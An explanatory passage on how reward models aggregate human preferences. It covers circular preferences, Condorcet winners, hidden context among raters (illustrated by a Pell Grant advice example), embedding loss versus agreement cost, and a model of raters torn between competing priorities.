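log-odds that A beats B = (score of A − score of B) + vector comparison of A with B

If D's score is 3 points above the others and the vector part never exceeds 0.87, D beats each of them at least 89% of the time, while the preferences among the others still form a circle.

In a test with one dominant answer and three in a circle, both kinds of model found the dominant answer first and learned the circle afterwards. The hybrid found the dominant answer sooner and ended with higher accuracy. The results on RewardBench 2 are closer:

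| Base model | Bradley–Terry | Best vector model | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise the benchmark's questions with several equally valid answers, where the hybrid also led. The percentages imply about 102 such questions, so the hybrid beat the better alternative by one question with each base model. Removing the hybrid's limit on vector length raised a Llama version's score to 71.25%, so differences between versions of the hybrid are about as large as its advantage.

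We also can't treat the vector part as a measure of how circular people's preferences are. It is separate from the ranking only if the vectors average to zero. Otherwise, it also favours some responses over the others on average, which is a ranking. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues found that the vectors averaged (0.13, −0.51).

Training also has to change, because no response has the highest score when preferences form a circle. Huang and colleagues train the policy against itself, making a response more likely in each round if it usually beats the policy's current outputs. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all equally often, the equilibrium policy produces each response a third of the time.

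Their best results came from a schedule that starts with a weight of 2 on the score and 0 on the vector part, then moves gradually towards equal weights. By the third round, the weights are 1.58 and 0.42. With Gemma as the preference model, this schedule scored 1.75 points higher on one AI-judged benchmark than equal weights throughout. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the ordinary score.

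### When a score still finds the best response

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why reward models work so well if pooled preferences can be circular. They start with the Condorcet paradox, in which pooled preferences are circular even though no individual's are. If a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A.

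Often, though, one response, called the Condorcet winner, beats each of the others in a majority of comparisons, even if there are circles among the rest. A Bradley–Terry fit can still give a different response the highest score. In the example adapted from Xing, A beat B and C 60% of the time each, but B beat C 88% of the time, so B had the most wins and the highest score.

Xiao and colleagues prove that this can't happen when each pair has at most one label, which they say is the usual practice. If several people have judged a pair, engineers can replace their votes with the majority verdict. In the example, A then has two wins, B one and C none, so A ranks first. Voting theorists call ranking options by how many rivals they beat the Copeland rule.

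However, the guarantee applies to the labels, not to the preferences of the people who gave them. If one randomly chosen person judges each pair in the example, A wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time. Using majority verdicts as labels fixes this, but it discards the win rates needed to estimate the distances between scores, which matter for training under a KL penalty. If the majority preferences form a full cycle, no option beats all the others.

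Circular preferences seem to be rare between chatbots, since Xing found little more inconsistency in Chatbot Arena votes than chance would produce. But that result averages votes over many prompts, which could hide circular preferences among the answers to a single prompt.

### Averages over people who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.

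Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when an answer mentions the grant, and 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2, but the answer that mentions it loses 80% of the comparisons. The reward model therefore gives that answer a lower score, and training removes the information that some students need.

If the 20% gained only 2 units, average utility would fall by 0.4, but every vote would stay the same. So no method could tell from these comparisons whether mentioning the grant helps on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm that sees only the choices can always recover even the order of the average utilities.

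When all pairs appear equally often, the fit still recovers the order of the responses' Borda counts. A response's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is its average win rate against the other responses. This is the dependence on total wins from the earlier examples. The order matches that of average utility if people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response and are independent of one another. The grant does not meet this condition, because opinions differ far more about it than about most advice.

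As the benefit to low-income students grows from 2 units to 10 and then to 100, the grant's vote share stays at 20%, because it can't exceed the share of people who benefit. The grant's score is therefore flat even though nobody's utility has levelled off, and someone who sees only the scores could easily mistake this for a saturating preference.

Disagreement can also make fitted scores drop where average utility keeps rising. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, options run from 0 to 1, and an option's average utility equals its position. Below 0.8, everyone agrees on that value. From 0.8 upwards, an option is worth twice its position in half the judgements and nothing in the other half. The Borda count falls from about 0.9 just below 0.8 to about 0.45 just above it. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda counts, so they would suggest that people suddenly like options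 much less once they reach 0.8.

One remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a distribution of utilities for each response. The first version gives each response an average and a spread, like the Gaussian model in the section on other questions, and has the same trouble telling the average from the spread. The second assigns probabilities to a fixed set of utility levels. r², the share of the total variation that comes from differences between responses, falls when hidden context matters more.

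In HH-RLHF, some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The average-and-spread version of the model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. The model had no information about which question each rater had answered, so the lower r² on the combined data shows that the conflict can be detected from the choices alone.

The researchers also collected pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs. The second version of their method did so in 32% of pairs when it used the average utility, but in 13% when it used the bottom 1% of each response's range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66% either way, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

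So a wide range can be a warning, and a cautious system can avoid responses that some raters strongly reject. With the Pell Grant, that caution might remove the information for everybody. A wide range shows that people disagree, but not who has more at stake.

Pooling judgements is therefore a way of counting votes, even if nobody chose it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists methods that make the voting rule explicit, such as personalised models, and cautions that some of this work exists only as preprints.

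### What a more detailed network can see

A reward model can score two responses differently only if its embedding distinguishes them. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that the choice of embedding affects how much disagreement the model encounters. They measure excess loss, which is how much worse the reward model predicts choices than a model that knows every win rate. Excess loss consists of embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as the same, and agreement cost, which comes from win rates that no score can match.

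In the Condorcet example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A two thirds of the time. The log-odds around the cycle add up to 3 × ln 2, or 2.08, while score differences always add up to 0. The best-fitting scores are equal, so they predict 50% for each pair, with an excess loss of 0.057 per comparison. If the embedding distinguishes all three responses, the whole loss is agreement cost. If it can't tell A from C, the model treats them as one response that beats B half the time on average (two thirds as A, one third as C). The cycle then disappears, and the same 0.057 is embedding loss. The scores are equal in both cases, so we can't tell from them which problem the model has.

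Dong and colleagues found the same shift in experiments with joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot answers. As they made the embedding more detailed, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate size, so they concluded that the richest representation isn't always the best.

That conclusion needs qualifying. A more detailed embedding that keeps all the old distinctions can reproduce any scores the coarser one allowed, so its best possible total loss can't be higher. If the measured total rose, the cause must be something else, such as imperfect fitting of many more scores. The split is still useful for diagnosis, because a larger network won't reduce a high agreement cost, and engineers would do better to look at who disagrees.

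### When one person is torn

People can also disagree with themselves. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person who has several priorities for how an automated system should decide. In its main example, the system chooses which of two groups a runaway trolley will hit. The person may want to save as many people as possible, protect their own family and avoid disproportionately harming some social groups.

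Each priority ranks complete decision rules, which specify what the system does in every case. To answer a question about one case, the person considers how much each priority would gain from each answer. They then add up the evidence for the two options separately, giving more important priorities more weight. Two quantities determine the response:

strength = evidence for the first option + evidence for the second

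decisiveness = evidence for the first option − evidence for the second

If the strength is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the strength is above the threshold but the decisiveness is small relative to the strength, the person is in conflict. Otherwise, they have a clear preference.

Choosing whether the trolley hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag might produce evidence of 0.01 on each side. Choosing between 1,000 strangers and one's mother might produce 0.45 on each side. The decisiveness is 0 in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model gives the two options in each pair equal scores and predicts 50% for both choices, without distinguishing the very hard choice from the trivial one.

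Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are special cases of theirs, in which both thresholds are zero and each case is evaluated separately under every priority. With zero thresholds, the person always leans towards one option and only noise makes their choices vary, which is how reward models treat every forced choice.

People who are torn between two options but must choose may pick at random. Their choices then look like noise, or like a plateau if the two scores come out equal. They may instead follow a habit, such as always favouring their most important priority, and so appear to have a firm preference when they don't. The wavering on difficult pairs in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues fits this account, though the fluctuations in Thurstone's model would explain it too.

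Principles about fairness violate the other condition, that every priority judges each case separately. Suppose a system must divide two identical parcels between two people, P and Q. The rater's main priority, with weight 0.9, is that each person gets one. The rater also slightly prefers P, with weight 0.1 on P's share of the parcels.

The rater's main priority is equality, but when asked who should get the first parcel, they can't apply it without knowing who gets the second. If the second goes to P, giving the first to Q is more equal, and vice versa. Across all possible rules these two cases cancel out, so only the rater's slight preference for P affects the answer. The same happens with the second parcel. A score fitted to these answers would give both parcels to P, which the rater values at 0.1, although they value one parcel each at 0.95.

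Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out completely like this, no number of such comparisons can reveal it, even if the researcher already suspects it exists. The choices look like those of a person who has a weak preference or chooses noisily. Priorities that cancel only partly can distort the fit and make a principled person look inconsistent.

Something similar could happen with chatbots. A rater may think that an assistant should either joke about both main political parties or refuse to joke about either. The rater can't express that view by choosing between one joke and one refusal.

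Flanigan and Si also test letting people say they are undecided, which, unlike the ties discussed earlier, can separate conflict from indifference. In their simulations, each of a person's priorities concerns one known feature of the options, and an algorithm picks the most informative questions. Forcing undecided people to choose caused large errors on some measures and modest ones on others. Letting them report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed, even when one answer covered both conflict and indifference. Like a tie, such an answer shows immediately that the evidence is nearly balanced.

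The simulated people answered according to the model, so the size of the gain for real raters is unknown. Some raters may say "undecided" to avoid effort. Reporting indecision also doesn't help with the parcels, because the rater has a slight preference each time and the main priority never appears in the answers. For such priorities, Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their principles and then using those principles to interpret their comparisons. That would recover information that comparisons leave out, though Wu's experiment with swapped responses is a reason for caution.
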